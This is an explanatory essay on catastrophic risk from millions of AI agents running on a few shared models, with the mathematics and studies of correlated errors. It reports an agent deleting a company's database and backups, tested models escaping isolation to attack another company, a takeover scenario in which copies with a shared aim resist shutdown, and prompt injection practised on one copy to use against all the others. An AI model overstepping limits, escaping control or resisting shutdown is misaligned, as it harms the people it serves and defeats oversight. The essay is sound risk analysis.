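# Mass deployment of AI agents built on one model as a route to catastrophe

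## The claim that the danger lies in mass use by customers

Most people who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, meaning harm on the scale of a pandemic or a major war, or worse, focus on the few companies that build the strongest systems. A less common view is that the danger lies among those companies' customers, including banks, power utilities, government offices and private individuals, who hand their work to millions of AI agents, most of which run on a few models. If the agents share a fault, they could fail together in many places before anyone has time to step in. This view combines several claims, some backed by good evidence and others by little more than a plausible story.

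### Models, instances and agents

A *model* is a trained AI system, stored as a single set of numerical weights that a data centre can run many times at once. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own instructions, data and task. Two people using the same chatbot at the same moment get separate instances, usually of the same model. Neither instance has access to the other's conversation, but instances of the same model share its weights and any flaws that training left in them.

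An *agent* is an instance that has tools and permission to act over several steps, for example to trade, send, edit or approve. The user of an ordinary chatbot reads an answer and decides what to do with it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), explains that the user of an agent sets only the goal, while the agent picks the means and changes them as new information arrives. It can recruit other AIs as helpers and act directly on outside systems, for instance by making a payment. The problem is that nobody has approved the means in advance. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine job at a company in April 2026 and, while trying to get around it, deleted the company's database and all the backups.

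*External deployment* is the use of a model by customers and the public, outside the company that built it. *Internal deployment* is its use inside that company, including for AI research. California's SB 53, a 2025 act on the largest AI models, makes much the same distinction. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and it gives developers separate duties concerning their internal use of models (*California SB 53*, 2025, as reproduced by AGORA).

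Several parties usually stand between the developer and the person an agent affects. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which a developer trains the model, a deployer adapts it for some purpose, a user puts it to work, and a recipient is affected by the result. The developer knows many of the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the user often doesn't know those weaknesses. Two rival banks could therefore buy agents from different vendors and end up relying on the same model without choosing to.

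### The usual view and its rival

Most people who expect a catastrophe from AI expect it to start inside the developer, which has the strongest model before customers do. Staff may run the model without the safety filters that customers get, and may use it for research on its successor, where outsiders see little of what it does. A model with aims its makers did not want would meet fewer obstacles there than anywhere else. Part of this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had cut them off from the internet and left their filters off, and they broke out and attacked another AI company, as Schneier (2026) recounts in *Essays*.

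Someone who holds the rival view need not deny any of this. The argument runs:

1. A few models serve very many agents.
2. Agents that run on one model err alike, so that whatever defeats one of them tends to defeat the others.
3. The agents' actions feed into connected systems, such as markets, power grids and cloud services, where what one agent does changes what the next one has to deal with.
4. People delegate more to agents each year, and lose the skills, staff and information they would need to step in.
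5. So a joint failure could exceed what society can absorb.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold in the same place, so concentration, connection and dependence must occur together. Evidence of any one of these is little evidence of the others. A million agents that write birthday greetings on one model can fail at once without doing much harm. The simultaneous failure of identical agents across a power grid is a nuisance rather than a disaster if engineers can go back to running the grid by hand the same afternoon.

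The third premise is the easiest to accept. In one essay, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, defines agents partly by their ability to interact with digital services, physical infrastructure and one another over extended periods and without human intervention. It describes them as limited for now to fairly simple tasks, such as managing calendars and booking flights. The range of tasks they can do has been growing.

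Delegation is harder to judge. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often over time and for a wider range of tasks, but asking for more help is very different from handing over a decision. Reed and colleagues see a risk even when a person keeps the final say, because people who approve an AI's suggestions all day may start approving them without checking. They also quote a prediction, from a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, that it will be hard to find anyone who is actually responsible for a decision an AI has made.

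However, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, adoption in fields where mistakes can kill lags decades behind invention, largely because testers cannot anticipate all the conditions a complex model will meet. Its example is a sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic, which did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. If such caution lasts, agents will spread fastest where a joint failure would do the least damage. But the caution may not last everywhere. In April 2026 the US government listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across its agencies, 70% more than in the Biden administration's last list, and Nathan Sanders and Schneier found nuclear reactor safety and public health among the subjects. Many of those uses are only plans, and the count does not separate agents from simpler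 tools.

### How many users, how few providers

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to OpenAI disclosures that the Chinese technology site ITHome compiled in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), so the number has grown twelvefold in about three years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026.

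At the same briefing, OpenAI said that its personal agents, called dots, had reached the $20-a-month plan. A dot is always on and acts without a prompt. It has its own computer in the cloud and can sign in to the user's accounts on websites with their permission. It can also make payments if the user confirms each one, though for now only some US subscribers have this feature. Dots are on by default in the version of ChatGPT for large companies, so a company can have agents that nobody there asked for.

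None of these figures measures how many agents are running. That number could be well below the number of subscribers or well above it, because a weekly user who only asks for a recipe runs no agents, while a single company account may run thousands.

The best recent figure on concentration comes from an insurance report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, in which Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so the largest must have more than a quarter. They expect a defect at any one of the three to hit thousands of policyholders at once. This matters to insurers because they can pay for scattered losses out of many premiums, but not for all the losses at the same time. Some of the report's contributors work for firms that would sell the coverage it recommends, but the market share figure does not depend on their judgment.

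Each large provider, however, sells several models in several versions, and a flaw specific to one set of weights would reach only the customers who run that version. An outage of the provider's servers would reach nearly all its customers, and so might a flaw from a training method that all its models share. The 80% figure is therefore stronger evidence for the first premise when the fault is the provider's than when it is confined to a single model.

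### Three outcomes under one name

Writers who warn about mass deployment have at least three outcomes in mind. One is an accident, in which no agent has an aim its user would object to, but many agents make the same mistake or their sensible actions combine badly. Gideon Lichfield (2025), in *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a column for Bloomberg, invented an example set in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a provider that much of the internet depends on. Agents at the affected companies automatically start up servers at other cloud firms, whose own agents mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies with their own machines switch to them, which makes electricity demand jump, and agents at the utilities impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars stop in the road and block ambulances, while millions of small investors' trading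 agents react to one another's trades. Hundreds of people die before IT teams restore some order.

Lichfield describes agents of "all different kinds", each doing what it is meant to do. In his scenario, a failure cascades because one agent's action becomes another's input. This requires connected systems but not a shared model, though a cascade would be worse or more likely if agents built on the same model made the same errors.

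Humans could also lose control slowly, without a day of crisis. Firms and agencies would hand over one task after another, each time for good reasons, until few people understood how the important systems work or could take them back. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to fellow researchers, Paul Christiano pictured AI systems that design and run factories, write most code, do most trades and monitor one another, with people relying on AI to tell them what is going on. He did not think this was bad in itself, pointing out that most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that someone does. In this scenario that someone is an AI system rather than a person, so the outcome depends on whether the AI systems deserve the trust.

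In the remaining version, many copies pursue the same unwanted aim. Christiano argued that a single misbehaving system would not be much of a problem, because other AI systems would oppose it or flag it for people to correct. But if all the most capable systems came out of training with the same defect, seizing control would become a winning strategy for all of them at the same moment. He compared this to a revolt, in which people hold back for fear that the others will crush them until they expect the others to join.

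Switching the agents off ends an accident, though with some disruption, but does little against a slow loss of control. By then nobody is left who can do the agents' work, and agents with a shared unwanted aim might act to prevent the shutdown.

### What would count as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. These thresholds are low by the standards of this literature. But the act also requires that the model do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person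 did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

Only one of the three outcomes clearly meets these conditions. The disaster Lichfield imagines kills several times the required number of people, but on a plain reading it would probably fall outside the definition, because his agents commit no crime and escape nobody's control. A slow loss of control lacks the single incident the definition requires. Copies that act together on an unwanted aim would easily qualify, because they would be evading control. The legislature seems to have had a dangerous model in mind, rather than a population of ordinary models that is fragile as a whole.

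Insurers instead define a catastrophe by the size of the loss. Trout and colleagues write that for insurers a catastrophe begins at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars, and that private markets can carry losses up to the low tens of billions. They call risks beyond that societal-scale, and include the collapse of critical infrastructure among them. They estimate that in the worst case a disaster with some $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years, as insurers withdrew cover, investors fled and firms stopped adopting AI. These secondary losses would be many times the direct ones, but US output is about $30 trillion a year, so society would have to absorb what looks like a severe recession, from which countries recover.

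Under a stricter definition, a catastrophe is global and lasting harm, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of people's power over their own future. Christiano used this definition. When a listener remarked that a power grid failure would already kill a large fraction of humanity, he replied that this was "maybe small potatoes" next to his subject, the disempowerment of everyone. Much of the disagreement over mass deployment arises because people use the word "catastrophe" for events that differ this much in scale.

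### Who claims what

Central banks that warn about AI in finance warn only of instability. The insurers' report treats correlated losses as a serious danger and lists loss of control among the extreme cases, but does not rank customers' use as more dangerous than what happens inside the developers. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives the example of a mistake in an AI-run smart grid that blacks out a country and brings society to a halt, but only to illustrate the kind of risk it covers, and does not estimate how likely such a blackout is.

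The security technologist Bruce Schneier often comes up in this connection, but the warning of a cascade across "millions or billions of agents" is Lichfield's, from a column partly about a book by Schneier and Sanders. Raghavan and Schneier make a narrower claim, describing an agent that does literally what someone asked and not what the person meant. Every copy of a model might have that failing, which would make it relevant to the second premise, but they do not pursue the point.

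A hedged comparison with internal danger appears in the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Agents' Accidental Architects of Chaos*, which suggests that the more insidious risk may lie in the interactions of many individually well-behaved agents rather than in one rogue superintelligence. Lichfield comes close to the same comparison. He complains that the story of a malign superintelligence has crowded out the subject, and that consultancies write about the risks companies will pay to avoid, which leaves system-wide risks to governments that hardly discuss them. Neither offers a way to compare the two dangers.

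Christiano goes furthest, since the scenario he called the "single most likely" route to catastrophe has AI systems "extremely broadly deployed" before anything bad happens. He put the plausibility of such outcomes in the tens of percent, and said that removing almost any single element of the story would still leave some risk. But his account gives only partial support for shifting attention from developers to customers, because the systems' unwanted aim comes from training, which the developer does, and broad deployment gives them the means to achieve it. He also tied the danger to how far deployment has gone. He thought that if every deep-learning system had turned on people at once in February 2023, when he gave the talk, people would probably have been fine.

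## What agents of one model share, and why large numbers do not average it out

Agents that share a flaw fail together only if something triggers it in many of them at about the same time. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a work on reliability engineering by Rausand and Lundteigen, defines the *root cause* as the most basic cause of a failure, the one that engineers must correct to keep the failure from recurring. A *coupling factor* is anything that exposes several items to that cause, such as the same software, maintenance staff or location. For AI agents, the shared model is mostly a coupling factor, and the root cause may be an update, a false report, an outage or an attack. A *common cause* is a single fault, input or event that makes many agents fail at once, whereas in a *cascade* failure passes from one agent to the next.

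### What customers' agents have in common

All instances of a model share the same weights, so if the model misreads a certain kind of contract, it is likely to misread it for every customer. But an agent makes the mistake only when it reads such a contract, so agents with different tasks, or with the same task on different data, will rarely make it on the same day.

Random sampling also makes instances differ, though less than one might expect. A language model draws each next word at random from the likely candidates, so two instances can answer the same question differently. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly. If it has a 10% chance of error on every question, copies answering the same question err independently, and a majority vote among a handful of them will nearly always be right. If it is always wrong on one question in ten and always right on the others, the copies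 err together and a vote does not help. Real models fall between these cases. If p is the chance of error on a particular question and m is its average over all questions, the correlation between two copies' errors on the same question is the variance of p divided by m(1−m), so copies err together to the extent that some questions are harder for the model than others.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much difference such variation makes. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of instruction and five samples of each combination. Groups of three or five programs then voted on each test. Groups from a single model achieved about a quarter of the improvement that independent errors would have given, and groups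 that mixed models achieved 44%. Varying the instructions made almost no difference. But the three styles were mild variations on one request, and customers' instructions differ far more because they set different tasks.

A developer can also change all the copies at once by replacing the weights or editing the default instructions, the text it places ahead of whatever the customer writes. Customers who let the developer choose the version get the change on the same day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by the Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee, treats a bad update as a shock that hits a whole fleet of agents at a time nobody in the fleet chose. Sampling and differences in data offer little protection, because the change shifts the output probabilities of every instance. Differences in task help, since a change that makes agents slightly more likely to grant exceptions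 matters a great deal for loan approvals but hardly at all for translation. Customers' own instructions also help where they override the default.

Many agents also read the same news, official statistics and reference documents. A false report can mislead any reader, but agents that share a model may also all misread a true report in the same way. Their actions still depend on their instructions and their customers' positions. A pension fund's agent and a day trader's agent may both conclude that a company is in trouble, but only the day trader's agent has a reason to sell that afternoon. Private data also makes shared errors less likely, if the agents give it enough weight.

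Agents act through tools, such as search engines, payment services and the software that connects them to databases, and they run in data centres that many customers share. When one of these stops, all the agents that depend on it are affected, whatever their tasks or instructions, unless they have a separate supplier. An outage is easy to notice, but a shared tool that keeps running but returns wrong figures may feed errors to thousands of agents before anyone checks.

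Finally, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that make an agent obey the attacker instead of its user. Anyone can buy access to the model the victims use, so the attacker can practise on one copy and then use whatever works against all the others at a chosen time. Random sampling makes the attack fail on some attempts, but it is easy to repeat. Giving agents different permissions is a better defence, because an agent that cannot make payments cannot be tricked into making one. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker's gain may grow with the number of agents while the cost of the attack stays the same. If so, each new customer makes the shared model a more attractive target.

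Changing vendors removes only some of these links. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share, from training data to the standard people use to check the systems' work, and notes that models from different vendors have typically learned from much the same public text and code. The usual engineering standard for independent checking calls for separate technical staff, management and budgets. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still have the same blind spots because they license the same model.

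### The part of the error that numbers leave alone

Large numbers normally protect against individual mistakes. If a million people guess the weight of a cow, most of their errors cancel. How well this works for agents depends on how strongly their errors correlate.

Suppose that N agents each make an error that is zero on average and has variance s², and that the correlation between two agents' errors, averaged over all pairs, is r. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances, each equal to s², and N(N−1) covariances, which average r·s². So the variance of the average is

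[N·s² + N(N−1)·r·s²] / N² = (1−r)·s²/N + r·s²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second term, called the *risk floor*, does not contain N, so adding agents does not reduce it. If the agents also have a constant bias, so that their errors are not zero on average, that bias adds error beyond the risk floor and does not average out either.

The same formula gives the *effective number of independent agents*, meaning how many truly independent agents would average out as well as the actual population does. Independent errors have an average with variance s²/N, and setting this equal to the expression above gives

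effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)·r)

A million agents with r = 0.01 are equivalent to 1,000,000 divided by about 10,001, or roughly 100, independent agents. A thousand such agents are equivalent to 91 independent ones, so the other 999,000 add only nine. A correlation of 0.01 is so small that one agent's error would explain a ten-thousandth of the variance in another's, and a researcher who compared two agents would see no connection.

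Suppose a million households let agents order the next day's electricity, and each order is typically off by one kilowatt, as often too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by about one megawatt, which a grid operator would hardly notice. If any two errors have a correlation of r = 0.01, the total is off by about 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Dividing the households evenly among three models whose errors are uncorrelated with each other would raise the effective number of independent orders from 100 to about 300.

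Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor for the average loss in the worst cases, which regulators care about more than the variance. In their mathematical model, dividing the fleet into separate segments limits how far a fault spreads from agent to agent, but only preventing the harmful action or ending the shared dependence lowers the floor. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows that such a floor follows from the assumptions but not how high the floor is in any real market.

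All this applies to errors that can cancel, like orders that are too high or too low. Many errors, such as wrongly deleting a company's database, can't cancel. Correlation doesn't change the average number of these failures, but it has a large effect on how many happen at once.

### Ten failures a day, or a thousand on one day

Reliability engineers have a simple tool for this, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part that strikes all the components together:

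λ = (1−β)·λ + β·λ

The fraction β (beta) is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen consider two safety devices, either of which is enough, that are both tested at regular intervals τ. If each device has failure rate λ, the chance that neither works when needed is roughly [(1−β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2. When λτ is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.000027 and the second is 0.0005, so nearly all the remaining danger comes from the common cause. The second term is the same for three devices that vote, so adding devices does not reduce it, much like the risk floor.

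Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails on 1% of days. In one case, all the failures are independent. In the other, a tenth of each agent's failure probability comes from a common cause.

| | All failures independent | A tenth of the failure probability common |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent fails on a given day | 1% | 1% |
| Failures on an ordinary day | about 10 | about 9 |
| Average number of failures per day | 10 | 10 |
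| Days on which all 1,000 fail | practically never | about one in 1,000 |

If failures were independent, a day with 30 of them would come less than once in ten thousand years. A company with enough staff to stand in for 30 agents would therefore be safe in the first case, but in the second it would be overwhelmed about once every three years, although its agents are equally reliable in both.

The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always hits every unit, whereas agents with different tasks would often escape. W. E. Vesely's binomial failure rate model of 1977 is more flexible, since it gives each unit only some chance of failing when a shock arrives. Suppose the common cause strikes one day in a hundred and makes a third of the agents fail. The correlation between two agents' failures is then about 0.1, the same as in the example above, where the cause makes all of them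 fail one day in a thousand. A measured correlation is therefore not enough to predict how bad the worst day will be.

There is no agreed way to estimate β. Engineers use records, expert judgement or checklists, and the checklist in a widely used international safety standard gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, critics find its scores somewhat arbitrary. These values describe industrial hardware, and the value of one tenth in the example is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

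### Why tests of single agents cannot show it

In either case, a company that watches one agent for a year expects three or four failures on random days. The cases differ only in whether other companies' agents fail on the same days, and nobody can learn that by watching one agent, however long they watch.

Pooling the records of all 1,000 agents helps, but the evidence still builds up slowly. If a joint failure comes once in 1,000 days, the chance that a given year passes without one is about 69%. To be 95% sure that joint failures are rarer than this, someone would have to watch all the agents for about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without seeing one. Developers replace their models far more often than that. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.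 They argued that when programs must be as reliable as those in aircraft, no experiment can justify assuming that they fail independently.

Testers can give many copies of a model the same difficult inputs in a laboratory and count how often the copies fail together. This finds correlated failures quickly, but only on the kinds of input the testers thought of.

The same problem arises when one agent checks another. Ghanem writes b for the chance that the first agent makes a mistake in a given situation and t for the chance that the checker misses it. The chance that a task ends in an undetected mistake is the average of b times the average of t, plus the covariance of b and t. Suppose the first agent errs on 10% of its tasks and the checker would miss an error on 10% of them. If the two are independent, 1% of tasks end in an undetected mistake. But if the checker would miss errors on exactly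 the tasks the agent gets wrong, it catches nothing and the figure is 10%. A checker built on the same model is more likely to come close to this second case, because a model tends to regard the patterns it produces as normal. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis for the case he cares most about, in which AI systems write, defend and attack software, because nobody has measured all three together.

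### Programs written separately that fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority decides. Engineers hoped that programs written this way would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not catch the same faults in every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

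Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that independent failures would have produced only 127 such inputs, about a tenth as many. Programs from both universities shared the failures, and roughly half of all the faults involved two or more programs. For example, some students checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

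Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They warned that their result came from one task and from short programs, and that it showed voting to be less reliable than the theory predicted, not useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents worked from the original specification, using 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of their 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, 27 never failed, but at least two failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using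 different tools did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools for which a correlation could be computed, 87 were pairs in which both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

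Joint failures among the AI programs were under four times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students' programs. This makes the AI programs look less alike, but most of the expected number comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and so would often have failed alongside others by chance. Among the programs in any one language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times more common than independence predicts.

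Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, the average number of failures dropped from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. A vote removes mistakes that only one of the three programs makes, so the worst program did little damage. But when two programs made the same mistake, they outvoted the third, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

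Neither experiment is direct evidence about a million copies of one model. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of tool, model and language only once, so they could test only whether different models share mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues did compare repeated samples from one model, and found them more alike than samples from different models. All three studies deal with short programs that have a single correct answer, and an agent that negotiates with suppliers may behave quite differently. The 1986 result also shows that the people agents replace were never independent, so a fair estimate of the danger has to start from the correlation that already existed among them.

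### When the shared judgement is right

Correlation is harmful only when the shared judgement is wrong. In the replication, none of the 11 programs that OpenAI's Codex tool produced failed, so a company that had used Codex for everything would have had complete uniformity and no errors. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found no mixture of models that beat the best single one, because the weaker models in a mixture lowered performance more than their variety raised it.

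The risk floor is r·s², so a very accurate model can have a low floor even if its agents' errors are correlated. Take a thousand people whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10, and a thousand agents whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.01. The average of the people's estimates has a variance of 0.1, and that of the agents' about 0.011. It would take about ten thousand people to match the agents. The agents therefore do better on ordinary days, but this comparison does not cover the rare day when all of them fail.

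Correct judgements also take effect faster when every agent shares them. If a model recognises a new kind of fake invoice, the fraud fails at every customer on the first day. If a company's accounts hide a loss and every trading agent that reads them notices, the share price reaches its proper level in minutes. A developer who learns of a fault can repair every copy with one update, whereas correcting a misconception shared by a thousand employees takes a lot of retraining. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and comparing the copies' answers won't reveal a mistake they all make. Knight and Leveson were writing partly against engineers who ran two programs side by side and took agreement as proof that both were right.

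## How alike the errors of language models are

The risk floor and the number of agents that fail on the worst day both depend on how much the agents' errors coincide. Researchers usually measure this by giving many models the same questions and checking whether the ones that fail give the same wrong answer. Most of these studies compare different models, while the argument about mass deployment mainly concerns copies of one. These comparisons are still relevant because spreading work over several vendors helps only if their models fail on different things.

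### Wrong answers that different models share

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied commercial systems that classified images, speech and text, and found that every available system misclassified some of the same inputs. The systems improved over time, but mostly on inputs that a competitor already got right, so the number of inputs they all got wrong rarely fell.

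*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. The data came from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI platform Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and one run by Stanford, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Random picks among the wrong options would match 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, and a third of the time on Stanford's, which have four. The actual rates, averaged over pairs of models, were 42% for Hugging Face and 60% for Stanford.

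When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies. On the Stanford questions, two models of average accuracy from different companies did so about 60% of the time. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted figure was about 74%. On the Hugging Face questions, the same increase in accuracy raised the figure only from 40% to 45%. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, so a customer would have gained almost nothing by keeping one as a backup for the other. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

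Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because test writers include wrong options that look right to anyone with a partial grasp of the subject. People who answer wrongly would often pick the same ones too. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and more accurate models may prefer them for that reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also takes account of how sure each model is. A model gives every option a probability. For each question they multiply the probabilities that two models give to the same option and add up the products, which gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. They compare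 it with c_exp, the agreement that two independent models would reach:

c_exp = a₁·a₂ + (1−a₁)·(1−a₂)·w

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option, and w is the chance that two random wrong answers coincide, which is 1/3 with four options. The measure, called CAPA, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models actually reach:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

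If two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is about 0.42, and most of their agreement comes from both usually being right.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own group. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, average similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy, including within individual subjects. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. They also had nine models grade free-text answers without access to the solutions, and each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. A company that uses one vendor's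 agent to check another's would probably see some of this leniency.

In the most recent test of this kind, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The level expected by chance depends on how that average was taken. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but nothing in the answers showed which one.

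Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to correlated errors, but part of it must come from the weaker models. Several of them scored below 70%, and their votes counted as much as those of the best models. How similarly two models answered depended less on which company had built them than on how good they were. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also built.

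Some shared errors come from faults in the test. Among the ten hardest legal questions, two asked about a resolution that the models had not been shown, one depended on a court ruling more recent than their training data, and one offered the answer "thirty percent (10%)". *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models make rough estimates of quantities and checked how much such faults affected the results. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items in its answer key as possible mistakes, and leaving them out changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. A faulty answer key can therefore explain a few cases in which every model fails, but probably not the general pattern.

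There are few good measurements of how alike people's errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The effective number of independent forecasters cannot exceed one divided by the correlation, so a huge crowd of people would be worth between 3 and 10 independent people, and a huge crowd of such models about 1.3. However, the human range comes from other research on other questions. Forecasters who know the same facts, human or not, will also err in the same direction whenever an event surprises everyone.

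### Questions that defeat every model

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. The paper then tests predictions based on those correlations for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 330 competition maths problems that all 67 attempted, 17 (5.2%) were solved by none of them. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and a more elaborate one that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. The prediction was right for two models, but it fell further below the actual rate as more models were added.

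Chen attributes the excess to problems that are hard for every model, which pairwise figures cannot reveal. With only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 8%. Every model would also appear to fail a problem whose answer in the key is wrong, so if the key contains a few such mistakes, correcting them would shrink the excess considerably.

Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions twice, once with answer options and once without. With the options, there was no question that every model got wrong. Without them, there were ten (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. When dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Customers' tasks are rarely multiple-choice, so the large multiple-choice studies probably understate how often all models fail on the same task.

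A panel of five language models graded the answers without options, and the models on such panels also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The average correlation between two judges was 0.39. Nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones by the formula for the effective number, and the measured value was 2.18.

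### Copies of one model

Copies of a single model make more similar errors than any ordinary mixture of models. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of repeated answers from one model, and 0.42 between the errors of six different models of similar accuracy. In the study of rough estimates, the correlations on the main set of questions were 0.91 for two answers from one model and 0.59 for answers from two different models. The copies' answers varied around the model's typical answer to each question, and these variations were practically independent of each other. Averaging many copies therefore removed the variation but not the error in the typical answer, as the risk floor implies.

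The same happens when a model gives verdicts instead of estimates. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times, and on its main test those ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model whose ratings were most alike, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the value from 1.116 to 1.123. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calls repeated samples of one model near-clones, with a correlation of about 1. That is a latent correlation, which estimates how alike the tendencies behind yes-or-no verdicts are and is usually higher than a plain correlation. On Chen's maths problems, the plain correlation between models was 0.53 and the latent one 0.78.

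Except for exact copies, whether models come from the same family seems to matter less than Kim and colleagues' results suggest. The study of rough estimates and the one on committees both found no clear difference between pairs of models from one family and other pairs. Mixing different models still helps, and Nogueira and colleagues found that it had an advantage over adding copies for each of their twelve models.

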